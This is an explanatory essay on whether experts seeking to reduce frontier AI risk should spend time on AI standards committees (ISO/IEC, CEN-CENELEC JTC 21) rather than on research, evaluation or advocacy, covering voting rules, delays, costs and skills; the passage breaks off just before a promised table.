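# The opportunity cost of AI standards work compared with other ways to reduce frontier AI risk

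## What standards committee work is and what it displaces

The opportunity cost of AI standards work is the value of what the people who do it could have achieved elsewhere in the same time. For example, a national standards organisation might offer a seat on a committee that writes AI standards to a safety researcher with a free year, or to a nonprofit that can spare one of its five staff. That person could instead spend the year testing models for dangerous capabilities or working with legislators on a bill, and few people can do either of these well alongside committee work. All three options aim to reduce the risks of the most capable general-purpose AI models. A handful of companies, called frontier developers, build these models.

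### What a technical standard is and who writes one

A technical standard is a document in which a group of experts records an agreed way of doing something. Some standards define vocabulary. Others describe how an organisation should manage a process, how to measure or test a product, or how two systems should connect. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy brief that uses roughly this classification, found that AI committees had so far worked mostly on vocabulary and had only recently turned to management processes. Work on measurement and testing, in which many safety researchers are experts, lagged behind.

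The best-known organisations that write such documents are two private bodies in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which run a joint subcommittee on AI. In June 2021 their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, which now writes standards for the EU's AI Act. All four are standards bodies, which publish standards by a formal consensus procedure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), by contrast, is a government agency. It issues guidance such as its AI Risk Management Framework on its own authority, without a ballot of national delegations.

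### How a committee reaches a decision

The members of ISO and IEC are national bodies, one per country in each organisation. A researcher who wants to take part normally needs a national body to appoint them. Under the procedural rules of ISO/IEC (2026), each member chooses whether to participate in or observe each committee, and participating members must vote. A new project needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and at least five of the members in favour must promise to provide experts, or four if the committee is small.

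Those experts form a working group and write the draft, acting in a personal capacity rather than speaking for their country. When the working group has agreed on a text, the committee sends it to the national bodies for comment and revises it until the chair judges that consensus exists. ISO and IEC define consensus as "general agreement" without "sustained opposition" on a point of substance from any significant group with a stake in the outcome, so it does not require unanimity. The committee's leadership decides whether an objection counts as sustained opposition. If it does, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it but need not succeed. The objector can appeal but has no veto.

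Two national ballots usually follow, one on the enquiry draft and one on the final draft. To pass, a draft needs two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. Abstentions and "no" votes without technical reasons do not count. The quarter rule is often the stricter one. If 30 countries vote and all are participating members, 22 votes in favour would satisfy the two-thirds rule, but the eight against would defeat the draft because they exceed a quarter of the total. An expert who wants to block a bad text therefore has to persuade several national bodies to vote against it. Improvements have to come early, because the final ballot allows no technical changes and the committee files any comments for the next revision.

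In Europe, experts also come through national bodies. Only CEN's national members can vote, according to *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, so a company or charity with an interest in the outcome has to make its case to its national committee. Votes are weighted, whereas ISO and IEC give each country an equal vote. Austrian Standards' *European Standards (EN standards)* puts the threshold for adoption at 71 percent of the weighted votes, although CEN's *Voting policy* now has separate criteria for standards that the European Commission requests. Once a European standard is published, every member country must adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any that conflict with it, as Small Business Standards explains in *How are standards drafted*.

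A nonprofit can also apply for liaison status at ISO and IEC, which requires approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote. The fuller kind of liaison allows it to attend committee meetings and nominate experts to working groups, while the narrower kind allows it to contribute to a single working group but not to lead a project there. Neither kind includes a vote on the standard. A researcher who only wants to see how a working group operates can attend at most two of its meetings as a guest of the convenor.

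### How a voluntary document acquires legal force

ISO standards are voluntary unless legislators or regulators make them binding by referring to them in their own rules. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade adds some pressure to follow them, because it gives international standards a special status.

The EU has made this a regular procedure. Its legislators write broad requirements into law, and the Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to supply the technical detail in a harmonised standard. The Commission checks the finished text against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity. The European Commission says this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the company has to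 show the failure. A company may demonstrate compliance some other way, but it then loses that protection.

This arrangement gives the experts on the committee unusual influence over public law. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission called standardisation a "private, independently operating activity". Seven of its officials had registered with JTC 21, where they could attend meetings and explain the law but could not vote or draft. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the Act, but it cannot rewrite the technical content. If a vague phrase in the Act becomes a specific test with a pass mark, committee members will choose the test, which is a large part of the appeal of a seat.

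The appeal of committee work depends heavily on which standard the committee is writing. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard in support of the AI Act in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, dates its legal effect to 14 October. The standard covers quality management for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes software for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Standards for general-purpose models, which are closer to the frontier, could also carry a presumption of conformity under *Article 40* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), but the Commission's requests to CEN and CENELEC have concerned high-risk systems. Until harmonised standards exist for general-purpose models, a voluntary code of practice tells providers how they can meet their duties, but it carries no presumption of conformity. An expert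 could therefore spend a year in JTC 21 working on rules for hiring software without ever discussing a frontier model.

Work in one committee does not always carry over to another. European standards bodies can adopt an international standard in full, and they prefer to build on international work when possible. When the Commission needed a standard on quality management, ISO and IEC already had one for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001. Its aims and definitions did not match the AI Act, so the Commission asked for a new standard. Someone who had worked on ISO/IEC 42001 in the hope of shaping European law would have had less influence than they expected, at least on quality management.

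### Four terms, and a kitchen

Comparing a committee seat with other work requires a few terms, which a community kitchen can illustrate. Twelve volunteers run the kitchen and serve 600 dinners a week, an average of 50 each. Because the kitchen has only one oven, a thirteenth volunteer would raise the total to just 610. The *marginal value* of the thirteenth volunteer, meaning what one more person adds, is 10 dinners.

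Suppose someone could either join a kitchen, which would yield 10 dinners a week, or drive a van that brings a weekly dinner to 30 housebound people. If a neighbour would have reached 10 of those people anyway, the driver's *counterfactual share*, the part of the result that would not have happened without the driver, is two-thirds, or 20 dinners. *Opportunity cost* is the value of the best alternative use of the same time or money. If the van is the best alternative, the opportunity cost of joining the kitchen is 20 dinners a week, twice what joining yields.

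A *person-year* is one person working full time for one year, so a volunteer who gives one day of a five-day week for a year contributes a fifth of a person-year.

The 600 dinners show that the kitchen matters. They do not tell the thirteenth volunteer where to go.

### Why an important standard can be a poor use of a year

Someone deciding whether to join a standards committee should compare the value they would add with the value of their best alternative. If V(n) is the value of the standard that n people produce, the next person adds V(n + 1) − V(n). That difference can be close to zero even when V(n) is enormous, and dividing V(n) by the number of people doesn't give it either, as the kitchen example shows. The Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, was urging concerned researchers to take part in standards work as early as 2019. People who argue for this work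 often begin from the importance of standards, and they may well be right about it, but importance concerns the total value rather than what one more person would add.

The difference can be small for ordinary reasons. Suppose a researcher proposes that developers repeat their safety tests whenever they retrain a model. If there was a 70 percent chance that another expert would have successfully proposed the same clause, the researcher's expected counterfactual share is 30 percent, even if the clause goes into the standard word for word. ISO and IEC also recommend that working groups stay reasonably small, and they allow a committee to cap the number of experts per country. Where a cap applies, a newcomer may take the place of someone who would have made most of the same points.

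The difference one volunteer makes can also be large. Suppose a committee needs five countries to promise experts before it can start a project, and only four have done so. A volunteer who gives a fifth country someone to nominate may determine whether the standard exists, while the thirtieth expert to join the same working group will rarely matter as much. Supplying missing knowledge can have a similar effect. If nobody in the room has tested a frontier model, one person who has might improve the text more than ten further specialists in quality management.

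Committee membership matters a great deal, then, but outsiders have trouble finding out who sits on JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. When the group asked the European Commission for the experts' affiliations, officials answered that they held no documents showing them. In November 2026, the Ombudsman pressed the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If the campaigners are right about the imbalance, independent experts would be scarce on such a committee, which is a reason to join, but they would also be outnumbered and might spend a year raising objections that the chair records in the minutes and does not pursue.

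### The alternatives and the questions to ask

Four other uses of the year come up most often.

- Technical safety research looks for methods that make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, or that let people understand what happens inside them.
- Model evaluation means testing a model for dangerous capabilities or unsafe behaviour.
- Legislative advocacy is work to persuade lawmakers to pass, amend or block a law.
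- Work on safety frameworks tries to change a developer's own published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a risk threshold.

These alternatives overlap with standards work. In a 2024 plan, NIST listed the testing and evaluation of models among the topics ready for standardisation, and interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, among those that still needed basic scientific work. At that point, someone who wanted a good interpretability standard might have contributed more to it by continuing to do research.

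The decision then turns on four questions, best taken in this order:

1. What does the seat cost? Fees and travel are part of the answer, but so are the hours, and the number of years over which a committee will go on asking for them.
2. Who is suited to it? Two people in the same seat can give up very different things. A gifted experimentalist loses a year of experiments, while a lawyer who enjoys drafting may lose much less and write better clauses.
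3. Will the standard bind frontier developers in time? This depends on the law behind the standard, and on timelines, the forecasts of when AI will match or exceed human experts.
4. What would the alternatives yield? The comparison has to use marginal values here as well, because research and advocacy can also be crowded.

Answering the questions in this order can save some effort. If the committee seat takes only a few hours a month, rough answers to the rest will do. If the standard can't bind anyone until the models it was meant for are already in use, there is little point in estimating the alternatives carefully, unless the committee offers other benefits, such as contacts among regulators or a draft that lawmakers can borrow before it is finished.

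## How much time and money a standard takes

In 2024, CEN-CENELEC put the average time to draft a standard that supports an EU law at 3.1 to 4.4 years. The committee can't start drafting until the Commission has adopted a formal request, which took another 1.7 years on average. That makes roughly five to six years before the Commission checks the finished text. Someone who joined a committee when drafting began and stayed for three years would usually leave before the standard was published.

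### The stages and their official length

The official timetables are shorter. *Opplæringstrinn II*, a set of training slides from the Norwegian national body, Standard Norge, gives the default path for an ISO standard. An undated CEN procedural document gives deadlines in months from the day a project is registered.

| Step | ISO | CEN |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the proposal | 12 weeks | Before the clock starts |
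| Draft goes to national enquiry | By month 24 | Month 11.5 |
| Enquiry | 8 weeks of translation, then a 12-week ballot | 3 months |
| Final ballot | 8 weeks, if the committee wants one | Opens in month 23.5 |
| Publication | By month 36 | After the final ballot |

ISO now skips the final ballot by default, which saves only about four weeks. Its project planner allows about 20 weeks for a final ballot and publication, and about 16 for publication alone.

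CEN's deadlines also allow as much time for revising a draft in response to comments as for writing it. Experts have eight months to produce a draft for the enquiry, and another eight months after the enquiry closes to deal with the comments and prepare the final text.

These deadlines give a European standard just under two years to reach its final ballot. The averages suggest that standards written for EU laws take at least 50% longer, and often more than twice as long.

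### How JTC 21 fell behind

The European Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first request for AI standards in 2023, before the AI Act had become law, and an amended one in 2025. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists the ten areas the request covers, including risk management, data quality, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. The standards were due by August 2025, and JTC 21, the two bodies' joint committee, missed that date for all of them.

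Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and runs a public website that tracks the drafts, blamed the complexity of the standards, the tight timetable, the standards bodies' limited resources and the size of the committee. Smith writes in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* that the committee has hundreds of experts from 35 countries, who argued about working methods and participation rules as well as the text. The Commission had also asked for standards in some areas that had no established practice to write down. More drafting hours do little to fill such a gap, but an expert who has worked on the problem might help a good deal.

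In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found substantive problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered. Delays like this are common in EU product law. Smith cites the revision of a European cement standard, which has been under way for more than a decade.

On 30 September 2025, the technical boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new projects from the JTC 21 committee that had no direct link to the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The freeze was to last until the requested standards had been through public enquiry and the working groups had dealt with the comments. Since the request concerns high-risk systems, anyone who wanted JTC 21 to begin a standard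 for frontier models would have had to wait.

Two weeks later the boards changed the procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the changes, which were meant to get the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small drafting group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments. If a draft passed its enquiry vote, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a final ballot.

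### The dispute over the shortcut

Several members of the committee objected. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, reports that critics feared a smaller drafting group and fewer steps would weaken consensus, and that some drafters thought the change was likely to seriously harm standardisation. The fast-tracked drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, where agreement had been hardest to reach. A small group could settle those disagreements quickly, but the people it overruled might not accept the result.

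CEN-CENELEC replied that the measure was exceptional and temporary, that every draft would still go back to its working group, and that the enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders. The chair of JTC 21 drew up an implementation plan with the working groups' leaders to take account of the experts' concerns.

The reply is fair on access but weaker on influence, because CEN-CENELEC also said that if a draft skips the final ballot, the committee will address the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard. An outside expert can still report a serious flaw during the enquiry, but the flaw will be in the first edition unless enough national bodies vote against the draft. That moves most of the influence to the months before the enquiry, when a small group of established experts writes the draft.

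A stricter version of the JTC 21 exception will become permanent. From early 2027, according to CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process*, new European standards in general can go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote, provided the committee has considered all the comments. If it makes technical changes, the draft has to go to a final ballot. The Commission wants to go further, and in October 2026 it proposed reforms that EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes as a way to make the system faster and give smaller companies more of a voice.

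### What JTC 21 has published

By early December 2026, the committee appears to have published one of the requested standards, EN 18286 on quality management. Its working group agreed on a draft on 14 October 2025, and the enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. A formal vote closed on 11 June, according to the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), so the standard seems to have taken the ordinary route rather than the shortcut. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July, and it took legal effect on 14 October, a full year after the draft was agreed, even though the working group had supported it unanimously.

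The other standards are at an earlier stage. The risk management draft went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, almost 15 months late, and CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date. German experts got a text in their own language later still. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), from the German national body, lists a comment period of 11 September to 11 November. The cybersecurity draft entered enquiry more than eight months late, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* forecasts publication on 12 January 2027. A draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), also reached enquiry in May 2026.

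The late-2026 target has slipped for at least two of the main standards. EU legislators have also postponed some duties the standards support, and the AI Act will now take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

Anyone who takes a seat pays for longer if the timetable slips. An expert who planned to stay until August 2025 would have had to stay at least another 19 months to see the risk management standard published.

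### The hours one participant puts in

No public survey appears to record how many hours a week JTC 21's experts work, or how they split those hours between meetings and drafting. This matters because time is the main thing a seat on the committee requires. Anyone who needs a figure could ask two or three people in the relevant working group about their hours in an ordinary month and in a month with a deadline.

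The load appears to be heavy. In March 2025 JTC 21 issued a health and safety paper, which is unusual for a committee, with advice on managing the stress that experts were suffering from their workloads. ETUC reported this in its April newsletter, where it also mentioned guidance on running meetings with large numbers of experts. That guidance suggests that the meetings were adding to the stress.

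In November 2025, for example, the working group for the risk management draft was going through requests to reconsider points in the text. It had finished with the definitions and the requirements for a risk management system, and was still working on the clause about the process. The draft reached its enquiry six months later. An expert who cared about one sentence in that clause had to be available whenever the group came to it.

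Reading time is easier to estimate. The English text of the draft is 71 pages, so one careful reading at ten minutes a page takes about 12 hours. Another eight hours for writing comments and discussing them with colleagues would bring the total to 20. Organisations can share this work. When two drafts came up for an internal ballot in June 2025, ETUC convened its AI task force to prepare a single set of comments, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. Comment resolution meetings followed, and someone also had to attend those to give the comments a good chance of being accepted.

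Other groups hold meetings too. The committee's task group on inclusiveness, for instance, meets every month. An expert who joins a working group to influence one standard may find that another group is writing the definitions the standard depends on, and then has to follow both groups' meetings.

### Travel, fees and pay

The amount of travel depends on the committee. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, told applicants for a standards post to expect two to six trips a year. JTC 21 held its November 2025 plenary over four days in Copenhagen, a manageable journey for most of its members. The ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI had met for five days in Sydney a month earlier. None of the contributors to ETUC's newsletter managed to attend the Sydney meeting in person, so they based their report on the meeting documents. An expert based in Europe following both committees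 should budget for at least one long-haul trip.

Europe has no common fee for joining, so the only reliable figure is the one the national body quotes. Documents can also cost money. DIN sells the risk management draft from 173.40 euros, which is a small sum for a company but annoying for a volunteer who wants to read several documents.

Published figures on pay are also scarce. AI Standards Lab, a nonprofit that drafts text for AI standards, offered 25 to 35 US dollars an hour in 2023. Experienced engineers and lawyers can often earn several times as much elsewhere. Many committee members draw a salary from an employer that wants them there, so the standards body doesn't pay for their time.

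The Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21. This is some evidence against the campaigners' claim that large companies run the committee, but the questionnaire counted people, not hours. If a company pays two employees to work on standards full time while ten academics each contribute an afternoon a month, the academics do a small share of the work even though they far outnumber the employees.

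### What the public purse covers

The EU gives yearly grants to four organisations that represent interests which might otherwise go unheard in standards work. The average yearly grant is 1.65 million euros for Small Business Standards, 1.37 million for the consumer group ANEC, 833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS and 366,000 for the trade union confederation ETUC. These grants cover work on standards of every kind, so they are a poor guide to the cost of following AI standards. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, while ECOS mostly just monitors the AI drafts.

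According to an evaluation the Commission published in 2025, EU funding offsets most of these organisations' costs, but the length of the process and the cost of taking part are still among their main difficulties. A nonprofit concerned with frontier AI would not receive one of these grants, so it would have to pay from its own budget or find a philanthropic funder.

Individuals can apply to StandICT.eu, an EU programme that funds fellowships for European experts in digital standards. It has paid more than 7 million euros to over 900 experts, or about 7,800 euros each. The money has supported some of them in influential roles. For example, StandICT.eu lists one fellow as convenor for CEN-CENELEC's quality management standard. The Commission says the programme's next call will focus on AI and harmonised standards. The Commission also gives grants to CEN and CENELEC, which can use them to hire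 experts where the committee lacks knowledge.

### A cost sheet for three years

The sheet below compares three levels of commitment. The hourly rate comes from AI Standards Lab's offer and the number of trips from SaferAI's advertisement. Everything else is an assumption that readers should replace with their own figures:

- A person-year has 1,800 hours.
- The full-time drafter makes six trips a year and the half-time delegate makes two, at 1,500 dollars each.
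- Both pay their national body 1,000 dollars a year.
- The occasional reviewer stays at home, buys three drafts a year for about 200 dollars each and spends 20 hours on each of them.

| Over three years | Full-time drafter | Half-time delegate | Occasional reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 5,400 | 2,700 | 180 |
| Person-years | 3 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Pay at $25 to $35 an hour | $135,000 to $189,000 | $67,500 to $94,500 | $4,500 to $6,300 |
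| Travel | $27,000 | $9,000 | $0 |
| Fees and documents | $3,000 | $3,000 | $1,800 |
| **Total** | **$165,000 to $219,000** | **$79,500 to $106,500** | **$6,300 to $8,100** |
| Total at $100 an hour | $570,000 | $282,000 | $19,800 |

Pay is the largest cost for the drafter and the delegate, so the totals depend heavily on the hourly rate. Tripling the price of every trip would add 54,000 dollars to the drafter's total, while paying 100 dollars an hour instead of 35 would add 351,000. The higher rate is probably more accurate for a skilled safety researcher, but the opportunity cost of the drafter's 5,400 hours could be far higher or far lower than what an employer would pay for them.

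An average StandICT.eu fellowship is worth about 9,000 dollars, at 1.15 dollars to the euro. That would cover the reviewer's costs at the lower rates of pay and about a twentieth of the drafter's costs.

A reviewer spends a thirtieth of the time a drafter does, but how much a reviewer can influence the standard depends largely on when they read the drafts. Comments that reach a working group while it is still writing can change the first edition, and a colleague in the group can defend them. Comments made at the public enquiry may be too late to change anything before the second edition.

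The drafter, however, may need more than three years, because at the average pace a standard for an EU law would still be unfinished by then. Each further year would add 55,000 to 73,000 dollars to the cost at the lower rates of pay. Leaving on schedule would save that money, but someone else would then handle the comments on the drafter's clauses.

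## The skills the work demands and how to divide the labour

A drafter writes precise requirements and persuades other experts to accept them. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has advertised a full-time job doing this. According to the *Standards Researcher* listing on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, the researcher would write and revise texts for ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC and NIST on subjects such as risk management and evaluating language models. The researcher would also sit on committees, argue for clear and effective language from an independent position, and work out what proposed wording would mean in practice.

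Experts in a working group have no national votes to trade, so they have to persuade each other with arguments. A drafter who misdescribes a safety test in front of specialists will find it harder to persuade them on the next point. Drafters also need to know what other standards already cover, because a proposal that repeats ISO/IEC 42001 wastes the group's time.

Negotiation is harder to learn from documents. A company may resist a clause because it would cost millions, or only because its lawyers dislike a term, and a good drafter finds out which before offering a compromise. It also helps to know what happens if the talks fail. When experts can't agree on a method for showing that a certain kind of system is safe enough, they can leave the standard without one. A company that wants to sell such a system then has to convince regulators without relying on the standard. That prospect gives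 the company a reason to keep negotiating, which a patient drafter can use.

Patience also matters because the same sentence can come up in the working group, in the enquiry comments and again at the next revision, and the drafter has to defend it each time without irritating colleagues they will need for years.

### How wording changes what a company must do

In ISO and IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. A company can ignore every recommendation in a standard and still claim to comply with it.

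Suppose a developer updates its released model with further training six times in one year, and two of those updates each use more than 1 percent as much computing power as the original training. Here are four invented clauses about repeating safety tests, with the number of test rounds each would require.

| Clause | Rounds required |
|---|---|
| The developer *should* repeat its tests after a significant change | 0 |
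| The developer *shall* repeat its tests after a significant change | 0 to 6, depending on what counts as significant |
| The developer shall repeat its tests after any further training | 6 |
| The developer shall repeat its tests after further training that uses more than 1 percent of the original computing power | 2 |

An auditor who thinks a change was significant can't cite anything in the second clause to support that judgment, even though the clause looks strict. The third removes the doubt by requiring a full round of tests for every small fix, which companies would reasonably object to. A committee might well settle on the fourth.

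A developer could then keep every update at 0.9 percent. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* recounts how US officials met this problem when they restricted exports of chips above a performance threshold in October 2022. Within months, Nvidia had a new chip on the market for Chinese customers, with one specification changed just enough to fall below the threshold. A drafter who expected the same trick would count the computing power used in all updates since the last test, and require the developer to keep a record of it that an auditor could check. Defining the evidence auditors would need is part of the job in a second *Standards Researcher* listing on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, from Security Level 5, which drafts security standards for frontier AI infrastructure.

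Choosing the threshold also takes technical knowledge. A drafter with no experience training models will have to ask someone who has it whether a 1 percent update can give a model a dangerous new ability.

### How the profile differs from a safety researcher's

Safety researchers look for new results, which takes experimental skill and usually a lot of programming. A drafter mostly works with methods that others have already tested. In its request to CEN and CENELEC, the European Commission described the state of the art as what experts accept as good practice, which need not include research that is still experimental. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) quotes this definition and labels the less mature measures in its catalogue as experimental. A researcher who joins a committee to promote a recent result may therefore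 find that it is too new for a standard to require.

80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, describes a profile closer to the drafter's. Its review covers technical governance in general, including auditing and government work, and names a quantitative background as the main prerequisite. Candidates don't need to be at the research frontier, and the ability to explain technical ideas to non-experts often matters more. Several experts told the organisation that being a "bridge" between technical and policy discussions was among the most useful skills. Policymakers in Washington often highly value the knowledge of people with a bachelor's degree in computer science. For many policy roles, political and bureaucratic skills matter just as much as technical knowledge.

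The review also warns that some of these jobs involve more writing and talking than building, which some people find frustrating. This is probably even more true of standards work, where a month's effort can produce one agreed paragraph.

Most of what makes a good safety researcher is useful in governance, according to 80,000 Hours, but many governance roles need less technical depth. A strong researcher could therefore learn to draft standards, while many good drafters could not run the researcher's experiments. Being able to do both jobs is not enough reason for the researcher to take a seat on a standards committee.

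### Comparative advantage

Deciding whether a researcher should do standards work requires considering what the researcher would give up. Economists say that a person has a *comparative advantage* in a task if they give up less than others would by doing it, even if others are better at it. Suppose an engineer with years of experience in product certification could, in one year, either get six useful clauses into standards or complete one useful experiment. A gifted researcher could manage eight clauses or eight experiments. The researcher is better at both, but gives up a whole experiment for each clause, while the engineer gives up only a sixth of one.

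If the engineer and the researcher each split the year evenly between standards and experiments, together they produce seven clauses and four and a half experiments. If the engineer works only on standards and the researcher spends an eighth of the year on them, they still produce seven clauses, but also complete seven experiments.

James Gealy, SaferAI's head of standardisation, fits the engineer's side of the example. He spent fifteen years in spacecraft testing and operations at Northrop Grumman and Airbus, where he gained experience in quality management, risk management and writing technical procedures, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). An OECD profile, *James Gealy*, adds that he trained satellite operators and helped test and launch spacecraft that resupplied the International Space Station. He now co-edits the European risk management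 standard and edits an ISO/IEC document on benchmarking language models and on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. His career shows that someone can reach influential drafting roles without a background in AI research, though one case doesn't prove the rule.

The engineer could also audit AI companies. 80,000 Hours expects demand for third-party auditors to grow, and someone with certification experience might do that job very well. If so, the engineer gives up more than one experiment by joining a committee. The argument also assumes that the researcher would spend the year on good experiments. A researcher who is between projects, or who has lost interest in the laboratory, may give up very little by joining.

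Training a newcomer can be cheaper than recruiting a scarce specialist. The European bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI see a need for more skilled standards experts and have started a three-year education project, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Call for interest*. The project includes internships, training in writing good harmonised standards, and a pan-European certificate.

### Do researchers who join committees publish less?

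Blind and Gauch (2007) point out in *Why researchers aren't standardizing* that very few researchers take part in standardisation. They describe an EU project that analysed answers from more than 500 researchers to find out why, and want universities and research institutes to develop a culture of standardisation. Lack of credit may be part of the problem. ISO standards don't list the people who wrote them, so a young researcher whose next job depends on publications has little to show for writing a successful clause.

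In a 2015 analysis of more than 600 researchers at Germany's Federal Institute for Materials Research and Testing, those who published more high-quality scientific papers were less likely to sit on standards committees. Researchers who had more technical and industry-oriented publications, or who had higher academic qualifications, were more likely to do so. Patenting was linked to less committee work in only a few versions of the analysis.

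The analysis used researchers' publishing records to explain who took part in committees, so it doesn't establish that committee work makes people publish less. Meetings may take time away from scientific papers, in which case a prolific researcher who joins will write fewer of them. Or people who prefer applied work may choose both committees and industry publications, in which case recruiting them displaces few scientific papers. Both explanations are reasons to look first among applied researchers, although the pattern may not carry over to AI safety, because most AI safety research is less like standards work than materials testing is.

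### Using less of a researcher's time

A committee can benefit from a researcher's knowledge without having the researcher as a member. Large companies often employ staff who follow the standards bodies, pass drafts to the right specialists for comment, and bring a specialist to a single meeting when the subject requires it. AI developers could do the same, and an independent person could fill this role for safety researchers who work elsewhere. At ISO and IEC, the researcher could attend a meeting as a guest.

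For example, a researcher might take a one-hour call each month, spend eight hours a year commenting on drafts and attend one four-hour meeting, for a total of 24 hours a year. The half-time delegate in the cost sheet above spends 900 hours a year, which is enough time for 37 researchers to contribute this way. Somebody still has to do the delegate's work, but it can be a person whose time has fewer valuable uses.

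Dedicated staff also learn how the standards system works, which few AI researchers have had reason to do. When Microsoft wanted ISO to adopt its Open XML document format, it placed experts on several national committees, and they influenced the discussion at ISO. A researcher who only sent ISO a good technical argument would have been much less effective.

The arrangement is weakest when someone proposes a compromise in a meeting and the researcher isn't there to judge it. The drafter can prepare by asking the researcher beforehand which parts of a method can change. The researcher might accept half as many test questions but refuse to let the company choose them. A drafter who knows this can agree to fewer questions without ruining the test.

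### Turning existing research into committee text

Much of what a committee needs is already in published papers, but in a form it can't use. To fix this for JTC 21, AI Standards Lab planned to have its analysts review the AI safety literature and rewrite it in the language of standards, using an internal style guide. The result would be checklists of sources of risk, the harms they can cause and measures against them. The original researchers would need to spend time on this work only if the analysts had a question. When hiring in early 2024, the Lab looked for strong technical writers with experience in a field such as machine learning, high-risk software or safety engineering.

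Gipiškis and colleagues used this method at the Lab to write their 2024 catalogue. Each entry describes a source of risk or a safety measure, much like an entry in a dictionary or an introductory textbook. The entries leave out when a company should use a measure, so that committees and regulators can settle that separately. In the testing example above, the catalogue could supply the description of the test, but the committee would still have to argue about the 1 percent. Gipiškis and colleagues put the entries in the public domain, so any drafter can copy or alter them without permission.

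The best measure of the method would be the number of entries that ended up in a standard, but the Lab doesn't appear to have published that number. Its catalogue covers general-purpose models rather than the high-risk systems JTC 21 works on, and much of the text may therefore have been more useful to people writing codes of practice.

Another option is to write a whole specification outside the committee and submit it when it is nearly finished. Adobe did this with the PDF format, which became an ISO standard. NIST is now trying a public version of this, which it calls "zero drafts". It chooses a topic, collects comments on an outline and then on a draft, and plans to hand the result to a standards body. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) announced the first full draft, on public documentation for AI, in July 2026. Anyone could comment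 by email until 16 September, according to NIST. A second zero draft, on testing and evaluation, is closer to what many safety researchers know. NIST also gathers views through listening sessions. A researcher could give a day to either document, although the standards body that receives it may still change or reject it.

### Help from AI tools

AI can now do a good deal of reading and drafting, but committee rules limit how experts may use it. ISO used to forbid AI-generated text in any of its content, but version 2.0 of its joint guidance with IEC is less restrictive. ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026) reported the release in June.

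How experts may use AI in standards work depends on who supplies the tool. Under IEC and ISO's *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, experts can use their own AI subscriptions for research, brainstorming and emails, but not to edit or translate a draft standard. They can use tools licensed by the ISO or IEC secretariat to edit and translate drafts. For tools licensed by a national body, the guidance says "maybe", because many of them are still on trial.

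A long draft takes 12 hours to read, but a reviewer can't save time by uploading an ISO text to a personal chatbot, because IEC and ISO forbid experts to put copyrighted or confidential material into unlicensed tools. The rules also affect AI Standards Lab's method. An expert may use a personal AI tool to find and compare twenty papers on a safety test, but can't put a clause written by the tool into an ISO draft.

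Neither body appears to have published figures on how many hours these tools save. The saving is probably largest in literature review and smallest in negotiation. Experts still have to attend meetings, because the guidance tells them not to use AI as a substitute for attending, participating or making decisions.

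## When a standard changes what frontier developers do

A standard reduces the risks of frontier AI only if it leads a developer to do something that the developer would not have done anyway. Five conditions have to hold:

1. A standards body publishes the standard.
2. The standard covers frontier models.
3. A law, a contract or an auditor refers to it.
4. The developer complies, and changes its practice in order to do so.
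5. The change lowers a serious risk.

All five conditions have to hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each has a 70 percent chance once the earlier ones hold, the standard has about a 17 percent chance (0.7^5) of lowering a serious risk. If any one condition has only a 5 percent chance, the total can't exceed 5 percent. It therefore makes sense to look for the weakest condition before estimating the others.

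Committee members can speed up a draft, argue for a wider scope and write clauses that make models safer. They have much less influence over whether a law refers to the standard or whether a developer follows it.

The table gives the position of five documents in early December 2026.

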